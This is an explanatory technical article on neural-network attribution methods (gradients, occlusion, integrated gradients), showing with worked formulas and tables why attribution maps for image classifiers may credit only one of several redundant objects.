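# Why attribution maps can mark only one of several equal objects: saturation, occlusion and integrated gradients

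## What do attribution methods measure, and what is saturation?

Attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. When the input is an image, the parts are pixels or patches of pixels, and researchers usually colour the image by the scores to make an attribution map. These maps help engineers check whether a classifier depends on an object or on its surroundings. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) also mapped the output of a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and found that the scores were concentrated on what appeared to be lesions of the retina.

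An attribution map is harder to interpret when the image contains several objects and any one of them would be enough to produce the output. For example, a photograph of two dogs still shows a dog if either one is removed. A map for this photograph may mark both dogs, one or neither, depending on the attribution method, how the network combines the evidence from the two dogs, and how nearly equal that evidence is. This is largely due to saturation, a state in which more evidence hardly changes the output, so the gradient is near zero.

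### The gradient, occlusion and integrated gradients

The main methods can be introduced with one image classifier, Inception, a 22-layer network used in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016). Its input is a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The network computes a raw score, the logit, for each of 1,000 classes, and a final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Below, x is the photograph, xᵢ is one of its numbers and F(x) is the network's output for one class, such as "Pomeranian".

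The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one number in the image changes slightly:

Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made maps for image classifiers in this way. The method takes very little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels at once. However, a gradient is the rate at which the output changes with an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model of future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10. If the investor puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into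 the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the total and the second only 100, even though the second has the larger gradient. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions exactly, because the model is linear. This product, gradient × input, is also a common score for neural networks, but there it is reliable only as far as F is roughly linear between zero and the input.

Occlusion does without gradients. It covers one part of the image and takes the drop in the output as the score of that part:

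Occlusionᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x with part i covered)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped significantly when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Occlusion is slow because the network must run again for each position of the square. The size of the square also affects the map. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, the scores were concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

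Integrated gradients, or IG, adds up gradients over a whole series of images. The series begins at a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence. For Inception, Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image, at which the output for the class is close to zero. From the baseline x′ the series, or path, runs in a straight line to the input x. With a black baseline, the images on the path are simply the photograph at every brightness from 0 to 100 percent. If α is the fraction of the way along the path, the score is

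IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

which is the pixel's average gradient along the path times the pixel's change from the baseline. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 percent.

The scores of IG have a property called completeness: they sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

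Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each small step along the path changes the output slightly, and that change splits into one term per pixel. Adding up these terms over all the steps gives the total change in output. If the output is 0.99 for the photograph and 0 for the black image, the scores sum to 0.99, and one can treat them as shares of the output. Gradients and occlusion scores generally have no such fixed sum.

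Occlusion and IG are closely related. Ancona and colleagues point out that, with a baseline of zero, a feature's occlusion score equals its value times its average gradient as it alone rises from zero to its full value, with all other features held at full value. IG also multiplies a feature by its average gradient, but raises all the features together. This difference has large effects on images with two objects, because covering one object leaves the other in full view.

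Occlusion also has a baseline, which is the colour that covers the patch. A black or grey image is a fairly natural choice for photographs, but other fields have no such default. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a "null" state is ambiguous in weather and climate data, where a climatological mean or a reference forecast could be appropriate, depending on what one wants to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two maps can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different quantities.

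### Saturation with a single input

Sundararajan and colleagues show the weakness of the gradient on a network with one input and one ReLU, the function that returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and all of that rise must be attributed to x because the network has no other input. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and gradient × input is 0 × 2 = 0.

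IG gives x full credit because its path includes the part of the function that still rises. At fraction α of the path, the input is 2α, so the slope is 1 in the first half, where 2α is below 1, and 0 in the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, as completeness requires. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives a score of 2 for the same example, which cannot be right because the output rises by only 1. Occlusion also gives 1, since setting x to 0 removes the whole output, so only the gradient fails in this one-input example.

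Real networks tend to level off gradually. The standard example is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and has the slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = 0 the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At z = 10 the output is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045, roughly 5,500 times smaller than at z = 0. The gradient never reaches zero, but a method that scores the input by its slope at z = 10 will give it a score close to zero.

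The softmax at the end of a classifier has the same shape. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, show that it multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by S(1 − S), where S is the probability of the class. This factor vanishes as S approaches 1. Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the factor, and *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) leaves out the sigmoid in the same way. This is only a partial remedy, because logits can saturate too. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues brightened thirty random ImageNet photographs from black (α = 0) to full intensity (α = 1) and recorded Inception's output. For most of them the probability had levelled off by about α = 0.2, and the logits and the activity of the intermediate layers also levelled off. They hypothesize that this happens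 late in training, once the network has learned the features well and the input lies far from the decision boundary.

A gradient map of a saturated output is rarely blank. Software displays the scores relative to one another, so even small gradients can look bright. For a photograph that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, most of the bright pixels in the gradient map lay to the left of the camera and above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so those areas were not needed for the high probability. The researchers report that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other photographs too.

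### Flat outputs, vanishing gradients and flat paths

Writers on attribution use "saturation" for several distinct conditions that often occur together. One is a flat output: the network already has so much evidence for a class that adding more hardly changes F. Another is a vanishing gradient at the input, which describes the slope only at the point x. The word can also refer to a flat stretch of the integration path, a range of α over which F barely moves. All three conditions hold in the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with input 2, and this overlap is one reason people confuse them.

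In trained networks, the output can level off without the pixel gradients falling to near zero. Miglani and colleagues followed the logit of the correct class along the IG path, averaging over 2,500 ImageNet photographs. In Inception-v3, a later version of Inception, the logit made 90 percent of its rise by α = 0.28 and was nearly flat after that. By completeness, the scores from the flat stretch can sum to only a tenth of the total. Yet the pixel gradients there stayed well above zero, and the vector of scores was about 2.5 times as long as the one from the steep part.

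This is possible because the output's slope along the path is a sum over all pixels:

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Where the output is flat along the path, the pixels' terms sum to nearly zero. The individual terms can still be large, because positive and negative ones cancel in the sum, and each pixel still collects its own term. *IG2* (2024) calls the resulting noise in the scores "saturation effects". Whether IG "solves saturation" therefore depends on which condition is meant. IG handles a vanishing gradient at the input, provided that the output rises somewhere along the path, but a long flat stretch can still add noise to the map.

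A path can also be flat because there is too little evidence. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a ReLU unit whose argument stays negative from the baseline to the input. Every gradient on the path and every IG score is therefore zero, even if a slightly stronger input would switch the unit on. Completeness still holds because the output does not change, so there is no credit to distribute. In an image with two clear dogs, the path is instead flat because the network has more evidence than it needs.

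### Two objects and three ways to combine them

To study that case, suppose that a photograph contains two objects, A and B, both of the class in question. Let a be the evidence that the network extracts from A, and b the evidence from B, with a = b = 0 at the baseline, and treat the output as a function F(a, b). A real network doesn't contain two such labelled numbers, but the simplified model still tells us about pixel gradients. If a pixel belongs to A and affects only a, its gradient is the slope of F with respect to a, times the slope of a with respect to that pixel. So when F is flat in a, every such pixel has a gradient of zero, however clearly the network has detected A.

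The network may combine a and b in at least three ways.

The capped sum, min(1, a + b), adds the evidence up to a ceiling of 1. It is the function f from above with a + b in place of x, so it can be built with a single ReLU. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a small network of this kind.

The maximum, max(a, b), counts only the stronger object. Image classifiers contain many such operations. For example, the max pooling layers in Zeiler and Fergus's network keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The maximum has no ceiling, so more evidence for the stronger object always raises the output. The function is flat only in the evidence for the weaker object.

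The sigmoid of the sum, σ(a + b), levels off like the capped sum, but smoothly. It equals 0.5 when both objects are absent, so with a baseline of zero, IG distributes only the rise above 0.5.

The outputs below are for a = b = 1 in the first two rows and a = b = 5 in the third.

| Function | Neither object | A alone | B alone | Both | Both at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
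| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid of the sum | 0.5 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 0.99995 | 0.9933 |

With these values, the capped sum and the maximum are equal whenever each object is either fully present or fully absent. They can differ only on intermediate images, such as those on the IG path.

All three functions are symmetric (F(a, b) = F(b, a) for all values), so none of them favours A over B by itself. However, a viewer may see two copies of the same dog as equal even when they supply different amounts of evidence (a ≠ b). Zeiler and Fergus found that their network's output was stable when they shifted or resized an object, but in general not when they rotated it, so a tilted copy of a dog may well supply less evidence than the upright original.

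Objects are redundant when each alone is enough to produce the full output, whether or not their evidence is equal. Under the capped sum, two objects with a = b = 0.5 have equal evidence but are not redundant, because removing either one halves the output. With a = 1 and b = 3, the objects are redundant despite their unequal evidence, since each alone brings the output to its ceiling of 1.

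## Why does occlusion credit one object or none?

Occlusion removes one object at a time, so if another object keeps the output high, the output drops little or not at all. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with their small network for the capped sum. It has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − a − b), and its output is y = 1 − h.

Now let a = b = 1. The evidence adds up to 2, twice what is needed for y = 1, so a slight change in a or b leaves h at 0, and both gradients are zero. Occlusion makes a much larger change, but it also gives both objects a score of 0. Removing A leaves b = 1, which is still enough for y = 1, and removing B leaves a = 1, which is also enough. Removing both objects would reduce y from 1 to 0.

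These zeros are correct as the effect of removing one object, but misleading as shares of the output. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same ambiguity for repeated features in general. If importance means the effect of removal, each repeated feature has zero importance, although one might prefer a method that gives them equal importance.

### Slightly unequal objects

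Suppose B is a little weaker, with a = 1 and b = 0.9. Removing A leaves 0.9, so A scores 0.1. Removing B leaves 1, so B scores 0. The two objects supply almost the same evidence, yet only A receives any credit.

The general formula shows where the 0.1 comes from. When a + b is at least 1, the scores under the capped sum are

Occlusion_A = max(0, 1 − b)

Occlusion_B = max(0, 1 − a)

A's score is the amount by which B alone would fall short of the ceiling, so it does not depend on A's own evidence. If a rose from 1 to 3 while b stayed at 0.9, A would still score 0.1.

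Two redundant objects therefore both score 0 under the capped sum, even if one is much stronger than the other. Under the maximum, max(a, b), the stronger object scores the difference between a and b, and the weaker one scores 0.

| Evidence (a, b) | Capped sum: A | Capped sum: B | Maximum: A | Maximum: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
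| 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Occlusion can credit only one object for two different reasons. Under the capped sum, the weaker object alone does not quite reach the cap. Under the maximum, the weaker object has no effect on the output while the stronger one is present. The scores for a = 1 and b = 0.9 are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from an occlusion map alone which function the network computes.

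### The exponential rule

A sigmoid never quite reaches its maximum, so removing an object always lowers the output. Suppose the output is σ(a + b), where a = 5 is the evidence from object A and b = 4 is the evidence from object B. With both objects present, the output is σ(9) = 0.99988. Removing A leaves σ(4) = 0.98201, a drop of about 0.0179, and removing B leaves σ(5) = 0.99331, a drop of about 0.0066. A has 1.25 times as much evidence as B, but its occlusion score is 2.7 times as large. With a = 5 and b = 2, A's score is about 20 times B's.

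To see why, look at how far the sigmoid is from its ceiling:

1 − σ(z) = 1/(1 + eᶻ) ≈ e⁻ᶻ when z is large

Before the removal of A, the output is about e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ below 1. Afterwards it is about e⁻ᵇ below 1. The drop is the difference between these distances, and the one before the removal is so much smaller that we can neglect it:

Occlusion_A ≈ e⁻ᵇ and Occlusion_B ≈ e⁻ᵃ

Near the ceiling, then, the drop is about exp(−remaining evidence). Dividing one score by the other gives

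Occlusion_A / Occlusion_B ≈ eᵃ⁻ᵇ

so the ratio of the scores grows exponentially with the difference in evidence. It makes no difference how strong the objects are in absolute terms. Evidence of 10 and 9 gives the same ratio as 5 and 4, although the drops themselves are far smaller.

The exact ratio of the two scores is sinh(a)/sinh(b), where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. For small z, sinh(z) is close to z, so the scores of two weak objects are nearly proportional to their evidence. The distortion therefore comes from saturation. In the table below, evidence of 5 and 4 has the same ratio as evidence of 0.5 and 0.4, but only the saturated pair (5 and 4) has very unequal scores.

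| Evidence (a, b) | Score of A | Score of B | Ratio | B's score if A's is scaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1123 | 0.0885 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 5, 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 4 | 0.0179 | 0.0066 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 5, 2 | 0.1183 | 0.0058 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10, 9 | 0.00012 | 0.000045 | 2.7 | 0.37 |

### How the colour scale hides the second object

Like gradient maps, occlusion maps usually show each score divided by the largest one, as in the last column of the table. With evidence of 5 and 2, the weaker object appears at 5 percent of full brightness, which is hard to distinguish from the background. By the exponential rule, the weaker object falls below half brightness once the difference in evidence exceeds ln 2 (about 0.7), and below a tenth once it exceeds ln 10 (about 2.3).

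On a fixed colour scale from 0 to 1, the scores of 0.0179 and 0.0066 for the dogs with evidence of 5 and 4 would both look practically black, and the viewer would conclude that neither dog matters. Two equal dogs with evidence of 5 would also look black on this scale, but rescaling would show both at full brightness. So whether a map marks one object, both or none can depend on a display setting.

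Other common ways of normalising the scores do not correct the imbalance. An algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses the relative drop, 1 − p_covered/p, where p is the probability for the uncovered image, and divides the finished map by its sum. Both steps divide every score by the same number, which leaves the ratio at 2.7. For evidence of 5 and 4, the normalised scores are 73 and 27 percent. The two original drops sum to only 0.024, whereas removing both objects would lower the output by about 0.5. The percentages are therefore not shares of the output, although they add up to 100.

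Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) give an example from a trained network in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. In an ImageNet photograph with several targets of the class "unicycle", ordinary occlusion marked only one. The exponential rule predicts this if one target supplies clearly more evidence than the others. But this is a single picture, and they did not measure the evidence from each target, so the network may have computed something closer to a maximum.

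*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) argues that methods based on local sensitivity highlight all visible instances of a class, such as every strawberry in a basket, because each one individually influences the prediction. This is compatible with occlusion crediting one object or none. Suppose that six strawberries supply evidence of 2 each to a sigmoid. Removing any one of them lowers the output by only 0.00004, but the drop is the same for all six, so a rescaled map marks them all. If one strawberry supplied 5 instead of 2, its score would be more than 20 times as high as any other strawberry's, and the map would show little else.

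With enough equal objects, the map goes blank. Ten such strawberries have a total evidence of 20, and removing one leaves 18. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds both σ(18) and σ(20) to exactly 1, so every score is 0 and rescaling the map can't reveal any of the strawberries.

### Probability, logit and competing classes

All these scores measure a drop in probability. For the sigmoid of a sum, we can remove the distortion by measuring the drop in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead. The log-odds of σ(a + b) are a + b, so removing A lowers them by exactly a and removing B lowers them by exactly b. If the evidence is 5 for A and 4 for B, their scores are 5 and 4.

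Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, score patches in this way, using logarithms to base 2. To avoid infinite values, they first replace p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. This correction reintroduces a little saturation. With 1.3 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, the corrected log-odds cannot exceed about 7.2 in natural units, but the combined evidence from the two objects is 9. The scores for evidence of 5 and 4 become about 3.1 and 2.1, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.25. This is still much closer to 1.25 than the ratio of 2.7 for probability scores.

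Using log-odds does not help if the evidence levels off earlier in the network. Suppose the logit is 10 × min(1, a + b) − 5. When both objects are present (a = b = 1), the logit is 5, and it stays at 5 after occluding either object. Both objects therefore score 0, whether one explains the probability, the log-odds or the logit.

In a classifier with many classes, the logit and the log-odds also differ, because the softmax compares the classes. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is σ(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the two logits. Covering an object can therefore lower the probability of its class by removing evidence for that class or by leaving another class relatively stronger. Zintgraf and colleagues show the difference with a photograph of an elephant for which the three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked similar, since the same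 features identify any elephant. The maps for the probabilities differed, and showed that the ears were crucial in deciding between the three.

This competition can give one of two equal objects a much higher score than the other. Suppose two dogs, A and B, each add 5 to the logit for "Pomeranian", but A also adds 2 to the logit for "Samoyed", a similar breed, so the Pomeranian logit leads by 8. Covering A reduces the lead to 5 and the Pomeranian probability by 0.0064, while covering B reduces the lead to 3 and the probability by 0.047. B's score on the probability map is therefore more than seven times A's, although a map of the Pomeranian logit would give both dogs the same score.

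An object from a competing class can raise both dogs' occlusion scores and reduce the ratio between them. Suppose dogs A and B add 5 and 4 to the dog logit, and a tennis ball adds 4 to the logit for its own class. The dog class then leads by 5 instead of 9. Covering A lowers the dog probability by 0.49 and covering B lowers it by 0.26, so the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.9. The ball brings the lead closer to the steep part of the sigmoid, where removing either dog changes the probability more.

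Covering an object of another class can also raise the probability of the class being explained, which gives the covered object a negative score. An appendix of *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different attribution method, contains occlusion maps for "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", which the paper describes as a possible sign of other, confusing classes.

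Occlusion can also show how covering part of an image affects a quantity inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus tested this on a photograph with several objects, including people and a dog. The strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the faces, but the probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the dog. They also mapped the most probable label for each position of the square. With two redundant dogs, that map would be the same everywhere, because the label changes only when another class becomes the most probable.

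### Patch size and stride

So far each removal has covered one object completely and nothing else. In practice, the square patch moves in steps, whose length is called the stride, and it rarely fits an object exactly. The result again depends on the remaining evidence, which now includes any uncovered part of the object.

Suppose, for simplicity, that two dogs each have evidence of 5, spread evenly over the dog. A patch over all of dog A leaves 5 and lowers the output by 0.0066. A patch over half of A leaves 7.5 and lowers the output by only 0.0005, about 13 times less. The scores of two patches that each cover half the dog therefore add up to far less than the score of one patch over the whole dog. Smaller patches make the map more detailed, but near saturation they also make every score much smaller.

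The stride can give two equal dogs different scores. Suppose that one position of the patch covers A entirely, while the best position for B misses a fifth of it. Then 6 remains when the patch is over B, and the drop is 0.0024 instead of 0.0066. A scores 2.7 times as much as B only because of how the grid of positions lines up with the dogs. A shorter stride reduces this error, but the network must run more often. A patch 50 pixels wide that moves in steps of 3 across a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 59 × 59 = 3,481 positions, though Qiu and colleagues, who use these settings, report 2,025. The method of Zintgraf and colleagues, which tries ten fillings at every position, took 20 to 70 minutes per photograph, depending on the network.

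A large patch may cover both dogs at once. This removes all the evidence, so the output falls to σ(0) = 0.5, a drop of 0.49995, which is about 75 times the drop for one dog. If the dogs stand close together, the patch positions that cover both dominate the map. Because the software credits every pixel under the patch, the map tends to be brightest around the gap between the dogs, which may contain only grass. If the dogs are too far apart for one patch to cover both, each dog scores 0.0066 with the same network.

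Researchers have mostly chosen the patch size by how the map looks. *Grad-CAM* tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 to be the best compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Zintgraf and colleagues preferred 10 pixels for the same reason, though they were surprised to find that removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect. Neither choice accounts for the distance between objects. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) observes that when a photograph contains several objects, smaller masks tend to give more precise maps in methods that cover many parts at once with random masks.

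### What goes in place of the covered part

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so covering a dog means replacing it with other pixel values. These can also provide evidence for or against the class, which then counts as part of the remaining evidence.

If two dogs again have evidence of 5 each and a grey square lowers the logit by 2 just because it looks unnatural, covering A leaves a logit of 3 instead of 5. The drop in probability then rises from 0.0066 to 0.047, about a sevenfold increase. The dogs still score equally if the square affects both the same way. But if the square stands out more against A's surroundings, lowering the logit by 2 there and by only 1 at B, A scores about 2.6 times as much as B.

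A blurred patch has the opposite effect, since it leaves rough shapes and colours in place, and a blurred dog may still supply some evidence. Inpainting, in which an algorithm fills the gap to match the rest of the picture, can restore even more evidence. If one dog is still visible, a generative model may well paint another into the gap. If the new dog supplies evidence of 3, then 8 remains and the drop is only 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues criticise grey, blurred and noisy patches because they produce images unlike the training data. They also doubt that inpainting solves the problem, because it replaces features rather than removing them, and a picture that looks plausible to people may still be atypical of the data.

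Zintgraf and colleagues compared two statistical ways to fill an occluded patch. One takes the patch from the same position in other photographs. The other draws the missing pixels from a distribution that depends on the pixels around the patch. With this conditional fill, a patch scores highly only if the network's output depends on it and its surroundings do not predict it. The resulting maps concentrated more on the object. In their experiments, the fill for each patch of 10 × 10 pixels depended only on a narrow border within a surrounding square of 14 × 14 pixels, so a second dog farther away could not influence it.

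The most systematic comparison is by Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They used five fills:

- the mean colour of the data set
- content from a random training photograph
- a single colour taken from the photograph itself
- a classical inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels
- inpainting by a diffusion model, a modern image generator

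They combined these with four ways of dividing a photograph, into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 regions, and with two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They tested all 40 combinations on 100 random ImageNet photographs.

In one analysis, Blücher and colleagues covered more and more randomly chosen regions and tracked the probability of the original class. The probability stayed highest when the diffusion model filled the covered regions. It fell steeply when the fill came from other training photographs, apparently because the pasted parts contradicted the rest of the picture. They conclude that the fill affects this curve most, followed by the number of regions and the network, and that the shape of the regions matters least.

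The network's training also had a large effect. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but one was trained with a newer procedure that altered the images more heavily. Unlike the standard version, it remained confident even when mean-coloured patches covered much of the photograph. Blücher and colleagues explain that it had learned to ignore uniform patches. For such a network, a uniform patch comes close to the ideal removal in the formulas above, so two redundant dogs should both have very low scores. In the standard version, the patch itself lowers the output, so the scores may be higher even though the dogs are just as redundant.

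Researchers often test an attribution method by removing the highest-scoring regions first and measuring how quickly the output falls. Blücher and colleagues ranked five methods and a random baseline this way and got 17 different rankings from the 40 combinations. Removing the lowest-scoring regions first gave 23. The number of regions predicted these rankings at least as well as the fill did, so the fill is not always the most important choice. When they combined the two tests into one measure, only 7 rankings remained. None of these tests focused on photographs with redundant objects, so they show how sensitive occlusion is to the fill, but not which object would gain from it.

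Qiu and colleagues tried to correct for unnatural images instead of looking for a better fill. A separate network gives each covered photograph a value s between 0 and 1, which is high if the photograph still resembles a typical member of some class. They then replace the drop p − p_covered with

p − s × p_covered

This is the method that marked all the targets in the unicycle photograph. The formula suggests it did so because s can still fall when the probability no longer does. If covering one unicycle leaves the probability at 1 but lowers s to 0.8, the score is 0.2 instead of 0. However, that 0.2 comes entirely from the separate network's estimate of how typical the photograph looks, since the classifier's output has not changed.

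The correction also did not consistently locate objects better. Qiu and colleagues measured how often the map's brightest pixel lay inside the hand-drawn box around the object. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the proportion rose from 93.3 to 95.0 percent. On Pascal VOC, whose fuller scenes can contain several objects, it fell from 85.5 to 80.7 percent.

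## When does integrated gradients credit one object, and when does it share?

Unlike occlusion, IG also uses the dimmer images on the path, where the output is still rising, so two redundant objects often share the credit. But one object can also get all of it, depending on how the network combines the evidence and how early along the path it detects each object.

Let a(α) and b(α) be the evidence from objects A and B at fraction α of the path, and suppose that A's pixels affect only a and B's pixels affect only b. By the chain rule, the scores of A's pixels then sum to

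IG_A = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a) × (da/dα) dα

In each small step along the path, A receives credit equal to the increase in its evidence, a, times the slope of the output with respect to a. A therefore receives no credit while a is constant or while small changes in a don't affect the output. The same holds for B and its evidence, b. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses this formula to measure how much credit passes through a single hidden neuron.

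### Proportional shares

A saturated output is not enough to make IG favour one object. Suppose that the output depends only on the total evidence, F = g(a + b), where g may level off as sharply as we like. Suppose also that the evidence from each object grows in proportion to α, from zero to its final value a or b. Then

IG_A = a × ∫₀¹ g′(α(a + b)) dα = a/(a + b) × (g(a + b) − g(0))

The integral is the average slope of g along the path. It is the same for both objects, so their scores have the same ratio as their evidence.

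For the capped sum with a = 1 and b = 0.9, the output rises until the total evidence reaches 1, at α = 1/1.9, or about 0.526. By then A has supplied 0.526 and B has supplied 0.474. These are their final scores, because both slopes are zero on the rest of the path.

| Function | Evidence (a, b) | Occlusion: A | Occlusion: B | IG: A | IG: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped sum | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
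| Capped sum | 1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| Capped sum | 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid of the sum | 5, 4 | 0.0179 | 0.0066 | 0.278 | 0.222 |
| Sigmoid of the sum | 5, 2 | 0.1183 | 0.0058 | 0.356 | 0.143 |

With evidence of 5 for dog A and 2 for dog B, A's occlusion score is 20 times B's, but its IG score is only 2.5 times B's. If each map were scaled to its largest score, B would appear at 5 percent of full brightness on the occlusion map and 40 percent on the IG map.

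Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property proportionality. In their example, the function is (x₁ + x₂)³, the baseline is zero and the input is (5, 1). IG divides the output of 216 into 180 for x₁ and 36 for x₂, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs. The shares are proportional both for this function, which gets steeper as the total grows, and for the capped sum, which levels off.

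The idea comes from the economics of sharing costs and profits. If a project's return depends only on the total amount invested, it seems fair to pay each investor in proportion to their investment. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use this comparison in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, but admit that the principle looks less natural in machine learning. It also does not suit projects in which participants contribute different kinds of things. Two dogs that provide evidence for the same class fit the comparison fairly well.

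Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that IG is the only method that combines proportionality with completeness, linearity in the function, independence from the units of measurement, and a rule against negative scores when no input lowers the output on its way from the baseline to its final value.

The proportional rule also applies to pixels if the output is a function of one weighted sum of the pixel values. A pixel's share is its weight times its change from the baseline, divided by the total for all pixels. Negative weights produce negative shares. In the earlier picture, the two dogs have evidence of 5 and 4, and the tennis ball has evidence of 4 for its own class. The dog probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993, and IG gives 0.493 to the first dog, 0.395 to the second and −0.395 to the ball.

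### Interchangeable objects

Sundararajan and colleagues proved in 2017 that IG gives the same score to two symmetric inputs (inputs that can be swapped without changing the output) if they have the same value in the image and the same value in the baseline. This result applies to two exactly equal objects even if their evidence does not enter as a sum. On a straight path, two inputs that start equal and end equal are equal at every step. Since swapping them doesn't change the output, their gradients are also equal at every step, and so are the sums of those gradients.

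IG can give different scores to inputs with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the product x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero and x₁ = x₂ = 2. IG gives 100/101 of the output to x₁ and only 1/101 to x₂, because swapping the two inputs changes the function.

An object consists of many pixels, so for two dogs we have to swap each pixel of one dog with the corresponding pixel of the other. If this swap never changes the output for images near the path, the same argument applies and two identical dogs receive identical scores. A trained image classifier meets this condition only approximately, because its layers sample the picture on fixed grids, its responses change near the borders, and the two dogs usually have different surroundings. Two copies of one dog pasted onto a plain background come close to meeting it, but two dogs that merely look alike to a person may not.

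The 2017 theorem also makes a stronger claim, that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, disprove it with a path that is straight when two inputs start equal and end equal but can curve otherwise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that another method, which adapts its path to the network, also preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, among paths on which no input reverses direction, only IG's both preserves symmetry and is independent of units. The even split between two interchangeable objects requires only that IG preserves symmetry, which remains true.

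However, the theorem applies only when the two dogs supply exactly equal evidence. If one supplies 1 percent more, the scores hardly change under the capped sum, but under the maximum that dog gets all the credit.

### When only the strongest object counts

When the output is max(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 0.9, the evidence at fraction α of the path is α from object A and 0.9α from object B, so A is stronger at every step after the baseline. At those steps, the slope of the output is 1 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b, so IG gives 1 to A and 0 to B.

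Saturation plays no part in this, since the maximum has no ceiling.

The size of the difference doesn't matter either. With b = 0.999, B still scores 0. If b increases to 1.001, A scores 0 and B scores 1.001. So a barely visible change in the photograph, perhaps a little more light on one dog, can move all the credit from one dog to the other while the output stays almost the same.

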